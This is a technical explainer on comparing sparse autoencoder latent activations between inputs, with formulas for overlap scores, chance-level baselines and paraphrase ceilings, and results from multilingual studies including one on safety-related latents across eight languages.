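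Putting a label such as "Prompt:" in front of the text replaced about half of the active latents at an unchanged phrase, many more than changing "Maya" to "Olivia" did. An evaluator should therefore keep the system prompt and formatting identical, or the score will mostly reflect differences in presentation. The latents may still carry the information that matters after these changes. Mei and Ma also trained classifiers on the latents of two models to recognize harmful prompts, and the same kinds of changes altered only about 4% to 10% of the classifiers' predictions.

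A third choice is to count a latent as active if it is active anywhere in the text. For a set of token positions $P$, the active set is then

$$A_P(x) = \bigcup_{p \in P} \{\, i : f_i(x_p) > 0 \,\}$$

Collecting every latent that is active on any token avoids missing one that is active only in the middle of the prompt, but the set grows with the length of the text. Bolik and colleagues warn that the set can approach the entire dictionary, and Karne found that pooling over all tokens by maximum activation pushed overlap close to 1.

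Bolik and colleagues instead match tokens individually. For each token in text $u$, they find the token in text $v$ with which it shares the most active latents, and then average over the $T$ tokens in $u$:

$$S(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T} \max_{q}\, \lvert A(u_p) \cap A(v_q) \rvert$$

The final score is the average of $S(u,v)$ and $S(v,u)$. Applied to 30,000 snippets of up to 100 characters, it produced groups that often made sense, including one made up largely of sentences about political summits and conferences. The score is a count of shared latents, not a proportion, so tokens with large active sets tend to score higher. It also contains no information about word order.

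### Deciding when a latent is active

With a ReLU SAE, the evaluator should choose a cutoff above zero. With a JumpReLU SAE, counting every latent above zero may be enough, because each latent already has a learned threshold.

Karne checked how far active latents were above these thresholds at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. An average of 22.4 latents were active per text, and the median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold. Only 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of their thresholds. This supports the simple rule, but a small change could still switch off two or three latents per text. If two inputs would activate the same 20 latents, but each loses a different two because they fall just below the threshold, the overlap drops from 1 to 16/20, or 0.8. Repeating the calculation with slightly different cutoffs is a useful way to see how much the score moves.

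A TopK SAE instead fixes the number of active latents at $k$ per token, or fewer if fewer than $k$ values are positive. When two inputs have $k$ active latents each and share $s$ of them, the Jaccard overlap is

$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s}$$

A TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents, which lowers the overlap when one input has all the properties of another and some additional ones. Suppose a tested input activates 20 latents, and a new input adds a property that activates four more. With a JumpReLU SAE, all 20 original latents can stay active, so the overlap is 20/24, or 0.83. With a TopK SAE and $k = 20$, the four new latents replace four of the original ones, so the overlap is 16/24, or 0.67. The scores differ even though the model's activations are the same for both SAEs. On a very simple input, a TopK SAE may also reach $k$ by including weak latents that have little to do with the text.

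Some SAEs that use TopK in training let the number of active latents vary between tokens. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained BatchTopK SAEs, which fix only the average number across a batch of tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, Karne used public SAEs that their developers had trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU.

When two inputs activate different numbers of latents, the difference limits how high their Jaccard overlap can be. If one input activates 10 latents and another activates 40, the overlap cannot exceed 0.25, even if all 10 are among the 40.

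### Four scores

Let $x$ be the new input and $t$ a tested input. The Jaccard overlap is

$$J(x,t) = \frac{|A(x) \cap A(t)|}{|A(x) \cup A(t)|}$$

It treats the two inputs symmetrically and leaves out activation strengths.

Coverage divides by the size of the new input's active set instead:

$$C(x,t) = \frac{|A(x) \cap A(t)|}{|A(x)|}$$

Coverage does not fall when the new input lacks a latent that was active in testing. Suppose the model refused a tested request because a latent for dangerous requests was active. If that latent is inactive on the new input, coverage can still be 100%, but the model may comply. Dividing the number of shared latents by $|A(t)|$ would reveal the missing latent, so an evaluator should compute coverage in both directions.

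Weighted Jaccard overlap takes the strengths into account:

$$J_w(x,t) = \frac{\sum_i \min(f_i(x), f_i(t))}{\sum_i \max(f_i(x), f_i(t))}$$

The weighted Jaccard overlap equals the ordinary Jaccard overlap if all active latents have the same strength. It does not show whether strength differs by the same factor for every latent. If one input activates exactly the same latents as another but twice as strongly, the score is 0.5.

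Cosine similarity compares only the relative strengths:

$$\cos(x,t) = \frac{\sum_i f_i(x)\,f_i(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_i(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i f_i(t)^2}}$$

Doubling every activation on one input leaves this score unchanged, which is a disadvantage if the behavior depends on whether a latent exceeds some level. Because the formula multiplies activations together, a few strong latents can determine almost the entire score.

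Suppose two inputs have 20 active latents each and share 12. Together they activate 28 different latents, so the Jaccard overlap is 12/28, or 0.43, and coverage is 12/20, or 0.60. The other two scores depend on the strengths, as these invented values show:

| Strength of shared latents | Strength of other latents | Jaccard | Weighted Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on both inputs | 1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
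| 1 on both inputs | 5 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 5 on the tested input, 1 on the new one | 1 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

In the first row, the inputs share their strongest latents, and in the second they share only weak ones. In the third row, the two weighted scores also differ from each other. The new input activates the shared latents much less strongly, which lowers the weighted Jaccard overlap far more than the cosine.

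Real latents also differ widely in scale. In the layer that Karne checked, the thresholds ranged from about 201 to 5,198, and the median activation was 518. Whenever the latent with the highest threshold is active, it contributes at least ten times as much to a weighted score as a typical latent. To prevent this, an evaluator can divide each latent's activation by its typical size on a reference set, as Mei and Ma did before training their classifiers.

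None of the four scores includes a latent's effect on the output, but an evaluator can use measured effects as weights.

An evaluator can also skip the SAE and compute the cosine between the model's original activation vectors. Bolik and colleagues compared this with the Jaccard overlap of active sets, using words from categories such as birds. Active sets recovered the categories no better than the cosine did. Their overlap was also almost unrelated to people's judgments of which members are typical, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and was more closely related to the similarity between the model's activation vectors. A test of shared processing concerns the model's internal computation rather than human concepts, so this is not a serious problem for it. But the results suggest that the main advantage of an SAE is showing the evaluator which latents differ, rather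 than providing a better similarity score.

### Comparing one input with many tested inputs

An evaluation may contain thousands of prompts. The evaluator can compare the new input with the most similar one, take the average over all of them, or pool their active sets. For a set of tested inputs $T$, these three scores are

$$J_{\max} = \max_{t \in T} J(x,t), \qquad J_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} J(x,t), \qquad C(x,T) = \frac{\left|A(x) \cap \bigcup_{t \in T} A(t)\right|}{|A(x)|}$$

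The average overlap is usually the least useful summary, because a varied evaluation lowers it even when one tested input closely matches the new one. Suppose one of 100 tested inputs activates exactly the same latents as the new input, and each of the others has an overlap of 0.11. The average is only 0.12. The overlap with the nearest tested input does not have this problem, but adding tests can raise this maximum and never lower it, so a large evaluation will produce some fairly high scores by chance.

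Pooled coverage rises even faster. Suppose the new input and each tested input activate 20 latents each, and each tested input shares four random latents with the new one. The Jaccard overlap between the new input and each tested input is then 4/36, or 0.11. After $N$ tests, the expected coverage is $1 - 0.8^N$. The last column shows the expected share of the new input's 190 possible pairs of latents that were active together on at least one tested input.

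| Tested inputs | Nearest Jaccard overlap | Pooled coverage | Coverage of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

After 20 tests, pooled coverage is almost complete, although no tested input resembles the new one. Coverage of pairs rises more slowly because a pair counts only if both latents were active in the same test. Pair coverage does not measure combinations of three or more latents.

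Measurements on real dictionaries suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) measured the share of a dictionary's latents that activated at least once on a reference set of short Wikipedia passages. The share was 97% for an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. If an evaluation activates that much of the dictionary, nearly every new input will have high coverage, whatever it is about. For two TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share was 72% of about 32,000 latents and 39% of about 128,000. Pooled coverage may therefore distinguish inputs better with a larger dictionary, and scores from different dictionaries are not comparable.

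Pooling is more useful for finding gaps than for showing that there are none. *Less is Enough* (2026) counts a task-relevant latent as covered if at least one sample in a dataset activates it, and uses the uncovered latents to identify what a generated dataset lacks. An evaluator can similarly list the latents that a new input activates but no test has activated. An empty list is only weak evidence that the model processes the new input the same way as the tests.

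### Matching latents by direction

All these scores count two latents as the same only if they have the same position in the dictionary. But a dictionary can contain several latents with similar directions. If one input activates one of them and the other activates a near-duplicate, the two latents add almost the same vector to the reconstruction, yet the Jaccard overlap counts them as a mismatch.

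Matching by decoder direction addresses this. Let $w_i$ be the column of the decoder matrix that belongs to latent $i$. For each latent in set $A$, the evaluator finds the latent in set $B$ with the most similar direction, and then averages the similarities:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \max_{j \in B} \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

A latent in both sets has a similarity of 1 with itself. In the example where 12 of 20 latents are shared, those 12 contribute 0.60 to the score. The score is 0.96 if the other eight each have a best match with a cosine of 0.9, and 0.64 if that cosine is only 0.1.

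This score is one-sided, like coverage, and many latents in $A$ can match the same latent in $B$. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses a stricter rule to compare two dictionaries. Two latents match only if each is the other's nearest neighbor and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The same rule could also compare two active sets.

Comparing latents by decoder direction can be misleading in some SAE designs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dictionaries in which each decoder column has only a few non-zero entries. Such a column cannot have a high cosine similarity with one whose values are spread evenly, even if both latents represent the same thing. With 16 non-zero entries out of 1,024, for example, the highest possible cosine is $\sqrt{16/1024}$, or 0.125. The paper therefore compares when latents are active. For each pair, it divides the number of model activations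 on which both latents are active by the number on which at least one is. Rare latents tend to get low scores on this measure.

### Safety latents in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar report both the Jaccard overlap and the decoder score. They translated TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 potentially harmful or unethical questions about technology, from English into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered the questions, and three other language models voted on whether each response was harmful.

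For every language and layer, Upadhyaya and Sikdar selected the five latents whose activity at the last prompt token best predicted a harmful response, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. They ranked latents by mutual information, which measures how much a latent's activation reveals about a label. The overlap scores therefore compare short lists of latents chosen using thousands of prompts, not the sets of latents active on two individual inputs.

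| Latents compared | Layers | Jaccard overlap | Decoder score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: harmful-response latents, Arabic and Russian | Late | 0.515 | 0.684 |
| Qwen: harmless-response latents, Indonesian and Vietnamese | Late | 0.598 | 0.752 |
| Gemma: harmless-response latents, German and Chinese | Middle | 0.429 | 0.616 |
| Qwen: English and any other language | Late | at most 0.125 | at most 0.248 |
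| Llama: English and any other language | Late | at most 0.033 | at most 0.091 |
| Qwen: harmful-response and language latents, both for Hindi | Late | 0.090 | 0.570 |

When each list has only five latents, one shared latent gives a Jaccard overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, and three give 3/7, or 0.43. The overlap of 0.515 between Arabic and Russian corresponds to roughly 3.4 shared latents. The shared latents alone would give a decoder score of about 0.68, almost the whole score. Matching by direction therefore adds very little for the language pairs with the highest overlap.

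It adds much more in the Hindi comparison, where the two lists share less than one latent on average. The remaining latents have a typical best match of about 0.5. They are related but not duplicates, since this similarity is substantial but well below the 0.7 that *How Pruning Reshapes Features* requires.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also tested whether the decoder score predicts the side effects of changing latents. While the models answered in Vietnamese, they switched off the Vietnamese harmless-response latents at layer 19 and replaced the harmful-response latents with those for Chinese. In Llama, the decoder score between Vietnamese and Chinese was 0.028, and the share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 0.4 percentage points. In Gemma, the score was 0.223 and the share fell by 5.1 points. In Qwen, the score was 0.809 and the share fell by 61.3 points. The rate of harmful responses fell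 in all three models, by 1.9 to 6.3 points.

The decoder score and the Jaccard overlap (0, 0.111 and 0.428) both predicted the order of the side effects, so the experiment does not show that matching by direction is better. The similarity between the safety latents and the language latents may also matter more than the similarity between Vietnamese and Chinese. In a repeat of the test in Qwen, with safety latents that were almost orthogonal to the language latents, the share of Vietnamese lines changed by only about one point, and harmful responses fell by 2.4 points instead of 4.0.

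The low scores for English matter most to an evaluator who has tested a model only in English. They seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal has much the same internal representation across languages. Five latents may be too few to show this similarity, since different latents can add up to a similar overall direction. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call their selection a coarse approximation. Another possible explanation is that the judges were instructed to count incoherent answers as safe. In a language that a model handles badly, some "harmless" latents might therefore predict incoherent answers instead of refusal.

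Evidence also suggests that short lists of latents can differ even when much of the useful information is shared. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compared the 20 most useful latents for a classification task across languages and found relatively small Jaccard overlaps. But classifiers trained on English still reached F1 scores of 0.888 and 0.903 on Russian.

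## Finding out how much overlap is high

An overlap score of 0.39 is high if unrelated inputs overlap by 0.13, but not if they overlap by 0.35. To interpret a score, an evaluator therefore needs two reference values, a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the overlap between inputs that have different content but the same language, format and length as the inputs of interest. The ceiling is the overlap between texts and their paraphrases. The evaluator has to measure both using the same layer, token positions, cutoff and dictionary as for the score itself.

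### Serbian in two scripts

Karne measured overlaps of both kinds in Gemma 3 27B using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert Serbian Cyrillic into Latin without loss, so the script of a sentence can change while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

The study used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, instructional and travel texts. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into the other languages. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest. The study also paired each sentence with a random, unrelated sentence in the same language and script whose length differed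 by at most three words.

The table gives the Jaccard overlap at the last token, averaged over all layers. The last column converts each score into the share of one text's active latents that are also active for the other, assuming both texts activate the same number.

| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard overlap | Latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
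| Wording | English and its English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, but the overlap between their active latents peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

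The last row is a suitable floor for the row above it because the two comparisons differ only in whether the sentences have the same meaning. Karne's baselines for script and language have a different purpose. The script baseline compares a Serbian Cyrillic sentence with an unrelated Russian one to measure how much overlap a shared script produces by itself. An evaluator would instead need to compare Serbian Cyrillic sentences with unrelated Serbian Latin ones to find out how much of the 0.73 depends on content.

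Differences in tokenization explain little of the result. The Cyrillic version of a sentence has about 15% more tokens than the Latin version, but the difference in token count accounts for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts.

The same general pattern appeared in two smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, but the scores differed. Changing the script gave an average overlap of 0.48 in Llama, slightly lower than the average for changing the language in Gemma. Using a dictionary with 262,000 latents instead of 16,000 lowered all the scores. An evaluator therefore cannot take a threshold such as 0.5 from one model or dictionary and apply it to another.

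The choice of token positions mattered even more. Overlap cleanly separated related sentences from the baselines only when it was measured at the last token. Averaging over all tokens gave erratic results from layer to layer. Maximum pooling gave very high scores but was no more useful, since an overlap of 0.95 doesn't distinguish related sentences if unrelated ones also score 0.95.

### Where the floor comes from

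Suppose latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of all inputs. If someone draws two inputs independently, the probability that both activate this latent is $p_i^2$. The expected number of shared latents is the sum over the dictionary:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|A(x) \cap A(t)| = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Each input activates $\sum_i p_i$ latents on average, so the chance level of the Jaccard overlap is approximately

$$J_0 \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{2\sum_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

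If all latents are equally common, the chance level of overlap is close to zero. With 20 of 16,384 latents active on each input, each $p_i$ is about 0.0012, and two inputs share an average of $20^2/16{,}384$, or about 0.024 latents. The chance level is then about 0.0006.

A few very common latents can make unrelated inputs overlap much more. Suppose five of the 20 latents active on each input are active on every input, and the other 15 come from the rest of the dictionary. Two unrelated inputs then share at least five of about 35 latents, an overlap of about 0.14. This is close to the 0.13 in the Serbian study, though latents active on many but not all inputs could produce the same figure.

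Real dictionaries contain some very common latents. In SAEs for GPT-2, Gao and colleagues always found the same two latents active most often. One was active on about 40% of tokens, increasingly often toward the end of the text, and the other on about 35%, mostly near the beginning. These two alone add $0.40^2 + 0.35^2$, or about 0.28, to the expected number of shared latents, more than ten times the total for the whole dictionary in the example with equal rates.

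*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that many common latents track things the model uses, such as the position in the text, the current context or the part of speech. A new SAE trained on activations with the directions of these latents removed had fewer common latents, which suggests that they reflect the model and not just the training of the SAE. They may therefore affect the output, but sharing them is weak evidence that the model processes two inputs the same way, because most pairs of inputs share them.

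Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare which species live in which places. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the expected overlap for two lists of presences and absences. If the entries of one list are present with probability $p_a$ and those of the other with probability $p_b$, the expected Jaccard overlap is

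$$\frac{p_a p_b}{p_a + p_b - p_a p_b}$$

They subtract this value from the observed overlap and test whether the difference could be due to chance. The formula assumes that every entry in a list has the same probability. For two active sets, this means assuming every latent is equally common, which again gives a chance level of about 0.0006. The real floor in the Serbian study was about 200 times higher, so almost any two texts would count as significantly similar under this test.

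The assumption is more reasonable for comparing two latents across many tokens, since each latent then has a single rate. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compares latents this way to count how many in its dictionaries have no counterpart in ordinary ones. A latent counts as novel if the tokens that activate it have a Jaccard overlap below 0.1 with the tokens that activate its best match. In a dictionary with seven non-zero entries per decoder column, 85% of latents were novel, compared with 60% in one with 200.

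Rare latents have low overlaps, so the paper includes a baseline with the same activation rates. This baseline replaces each latent with 20 random sets of tokens, each as large as the set that activates the latent. In the first case 97% of the random sets counted as novel, and in the second 100% did. The real latents therefore matched the ordinary dictionaries better than chance, and rarity explains part of the high novelty. In a second baseline, which compared two ordinary SAEs with different seeds, 68% of latents were novel, so a rate of 85% is high but 60% is not.

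An evaluator can build a similar baseline for inputs by generating random active sets in which each latent appears at its usual rate. Real unrelated inputs are usually better, because they preserve which latents occur together. For example, a text about football may activate latents for sport, teams and scores. When latents occur together, the number shared varies more from pair to pair, although the expected number stays the same because the formula above holds even if latents depend on each other. Most unrelated pairs share none of the three football latents, but a few share all of them, so high overlaps occur by chance more often than they do with random sets.

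### Choosing the unrelated inputs

The inputs for the floor should resemble the real ones in everything except the property of interest. This includes format, which is easy to overlook. In Mei and Ma's experiment, a label in front of the prompt had a large effect. If the tested and new inputs share a chat template and the unrelated inputs do not, the floor will be too low, and overlap caused by the template will look like shared content.

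The baseline also has to use the same languages as the inputs being compared. If latent $i$ is active at rate $p_i$ in English and $q_i$ in Russian, the expected number of latents that an English and a Russian input share by chance is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. A latent that is active on almost all English text and almost no Russian text adds almost nothing to this number, but it adds nearly one to the number for two English inputs.

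The overlap between unrelated inputs may also be too low a baseline. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained classifiers to recognize grammatical concepts, such as gender or number, from the models' activations, and listed the 32 latents with the most influence on each classifier. These lists overlapped by up to 50% for the same concept in different languages.

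For comparison, the overlap between different concepts averaged 13.9%. This figure covers only latents that were influential in at least two languages, so it is not an exact baseline for the first figure. But singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their latents, probably because many languages express both in the same word. An overlap of 40% would therefore look high compared with the average, even though two different concepts can reach it.

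In tests of refusal, the comparison is a harmless request on the same topic. Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model processes a harmful request in Tajik like the harmful English requests in an evaluation. To measure the floor, the evaluator should include harmless Tajik requests with similar words, length and format. If these overlap with the harmful English requests as much as the harmful Tajik request does, the score reflects the topic rather than the harm.

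If the score is a new input's overlap with the nearest of many tested inputs, the floor has to be the highest of equally many overlaps between unrelated inputs. Suppose overlaps between unrelated inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 1,000 such overlaps would average about 0.29, so a new input with a nearest overlap of 0.28 would be no closer to the tested inputs than an unrelated input typically is.

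The whole distribution of unrelated scores is more useful than its average alone. If $N$ unrelated inputs go through the same procedure and $n$ of them score at least as high as the new input, the probability of such a score by chance is about $(n+1)/(N+1)$. With 300 unrelated inputs, the lowest possible value is 1/301, or 0.3%. A low value means that the overlap is unlikely to be an accident, but not that it is large. An overlap of 0.20 can be very unlikely by chance and still leave most of the latents different.

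### Ceilings and corrected scores

An evaluator can combine the floor $J_0$ and the ceiling $J_1$ into a corrected score:

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{J - J_0}{J_1 - J_0}$$

This is 0 for inputs that overlap no more than unrelated ones and 1 for inputs that reach the ceiling. For the English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, a ceiling of 1 gives

$$\frac{0.39 - 0.13}{1 - 0.13} = 0.30$$

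But even English paraphrases of English sentences reached only 0.63, so a ceiling of 1 is unrealistic. With 0.63 as the ceiling, the corrected score is 0.26/0.50, or 0.52. This second figure is rough because the ceiling comes from two English texts, while the floor comes from an English text and a Russian one. Neither figure is the share of the model's computation that the two inputs have in common.

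The highest overlap to expect depends on the dictionary as well as the model. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and compared rare latents (active between 0.5% and 5% of the time) with common ones (active at least half the time). In the smallest dictionary, with 3,072 latents, rare latents stayed active in 65.0% of cases and common ones in 99.8%. In the largest, with 12,288 latents, rare latents stayed active in 58.5% of cases and common ones in 95.6%.

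If two active sets of equal size share 65% of their latents, their Jaccard overlap is 0.48. An evaluator who compares only rare latents may therefore get an overlap below 0.5 for two versions of the same sentence. Comparing common latents gives a much higher overlap for such pairs, but also for very different inputs, because a latent that is active on most text will usually be active on both.

Larger dictionaries also had more active latents per token, so Huang and colleagues varied the two separately. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 reduced the average for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstructions became more accurate as the number of active latents increased, so a dictionary that reconstructs activations better can be worse for comparing inputs.

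The TopK cutoff seems to be the main reason latents become inactive after paraphrasing. Among active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Losses near the cutoff don't necessarily mean that the model represents different content. Other losses reflect real differences between the texts, because some latents respond to particular words or grammar, which a paraphrase changes. Both kinds of loss lower the ceiling on overlap, so an evaluator should measure that ceiling with the same dictionary as the main comparison and on similar texts.

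### Translated paragraphs and text length

In the 2025 study that found 20 of 27 multilingual antonym units active in all three of its languages, Anthropic researchers also had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. They recorded which units were active anywhere in each text, then computed the Jaccard overlap between translations for each layer and pair of languages. Their baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

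Units in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while units in the middle layers were more often shared by several. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap between languages than a smaller model did, especially for two pairs that do not share an alphabet, English and Chinese, and French and Chinese. Anthropic describes the study as evidence that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages". The researchers' experiment swapping antonym units for synonym units supports that conclusion, which overlap alone would not justify.

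Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar pattern across layers in models that they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each unit from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all five). Scores were highest in the middle layers whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training data, and also in a model trained without English, but not in a model with only four layers. The final layers contained a few language-specific units that were active very often. Such units raise the floor for two texts in the same language, so the floor needs to be measured separately at each layer.

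Because these active sets cover whole texts, the overlap expected by chance rises with text length. If a latent is active on a fraction $r$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the probability that it is active at least once in $T$ tokens is $1-(1-r)^T$. The table applies this formula to a dictionary of 16,384 equally common latents with 20 active per token.

| Tokens in each text | Average size of active set | Overlap by chance |
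|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 199 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1,884 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 11,554 | 0.54 |

The tokens of a real text are not independent. A text that stays on one topic activates the same latents repeatedly, so its active set grows more slowly than it would with independent tokens. The set still grows with length, so two long texts can have a high overlap even if they are about different things.

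Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap between translations rises with the length of the text, and considers two explanations. Longer texts may accumulate activations unrelated to their meaning, such as weak activations that occur by mistake or activations of units that track position in the text. Alternatively, the model may build up a fuller representation of the content as it reads more context, and this representation may be more similar across languages.

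To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared English paragraphs with their French translations using only the first sentences, then only the last. Sentences are about equally long at both ends of a paragraph, so accumulation should affect both comparisons equally. For most paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more with their translations than the first sentences did. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences tended to overlap more. Anthropic argues that both results favor the second explanation, because a fuller representation should make translations more similar and unrelated texts less similar.

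The result for unrelated paragraphs is particularly useful because units that become more active toward the end of a text could make the last sentences of translations more similar, but would do the same for unrelated paragraphs. However, the test does not show that accumulation is unimportant for whole paragraphs. Comparing single sentences removes the effect of length without measuring it, so both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

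In either case, an evaluator should set the floor using inputs that match the test inputs in length. Token position also matters, because the features for a phrase at the start of one prompt may overlap less with those for the same phrase at the end of another, even if the model processes both prompts the same way.

### Labeled latents that miss the same meaning

An average overlap does not show which latents disappear when a text changes language. Karne therefore followed individual latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These latents are good candidates for representing meaning, since the two texts differ in words, language and script. Their labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE latents. A language model discarded about a third of the labels, mostly because they described spelling, formatting or particular tokens instead of content.

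Karne then counted how often the remaining latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. Unrelated sentences serve as a baseline, since a latent for a specific meaning should usually be inactive on them.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
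| Serbian Latin | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| Unrelated Russian sentence | 76.8% | 82.1% | 96.0% | 95.1% |

At layer 53, the latents missed the meaning in Serbian about four times as often as in an English paraphrase (30.1% versus 7.3% on average). One latent labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

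The comparison with English exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Karne chose latents that were already active on the English original, so they had a good chance of being active on an English paraphrase too. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem. At layer 16, the latents failed to activate on Cyrillic and Latin sentences about equally often, but at layer 53 they failed on Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as on Latin ones. The likely reason is a lack of training data. English accounts for roughly 40 to 45% of web pages in a large public archive, Russian 6 to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, and people write Serbian more often in Latin script. But the study did not vary the training data, so this is a hypothesis.

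Some misses occur on sentences that don't contain the labeled concept, so they aren't failures to recognize it. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label fit the latent's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labeled concept was present, at least partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a latent labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label evidently left out part of what activates the latent, so a reader could not have predicted the latent's behavior in any language.

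These results make a missing latent hard for an evaluator to interpret. If a latent for dangerous requests is active in English and inactive in Serbian Cyrillic, the model may have failed to recognize the danger. Alternatively, it may have recognized the danger and activated a different latent, perhaps a more general one. Karne raises this second possibility but does not examine which latents became active in place of the missing ones.

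## When the same content activates different latents

When a latent is active on an English sentence but not on its translation, the model may be processing the two sentences differently, or the difference may come only from how the SAE divides activations into latents. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely, which does not require giving each concept its own latent.

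### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for Base64 text that Bricken and colleagues found in a small dictionary. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

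Splitting can lower the overlap between two inputs without any change in the model's activations. Suppose two requests each activate 10 latents in a small dictionary and share eight of them. The overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. In a larger dictionary, three of the shared latents have each split in two, and the two requests activate different halves of each. Both requests still activate 10 latents but share only five, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. This may be one reason the scores in the Serbian study fell when Karne used a dictionary with 262,000 latents instead of 16,000.

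A larger dictionary can also merge concepts that a smaller one represents separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and each shape. A blue square and a blue circle then share only the "blue" latent, an overlap of 1/3. A larger dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so the two inputs would share no latents. The sparsity penalty favors the larger dictionary because it needs only one active latent per input instead of two.

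### Whether one dictionary size is right

If some dictionary size gave the model's true features, an evaluator could use that size and ignore the others. A dictionary of that size would have to be complete, with no features missing, and atomic, with no latent that combines others. Leask and colleagues looked for such a size using eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

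One can test whether a dictionary is complete by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into it. A latent that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it mostly duplicates information already there. In GPT-2, latents that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

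To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" represented each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 components. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, had components for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they leave out a good deal of what many latents contain.

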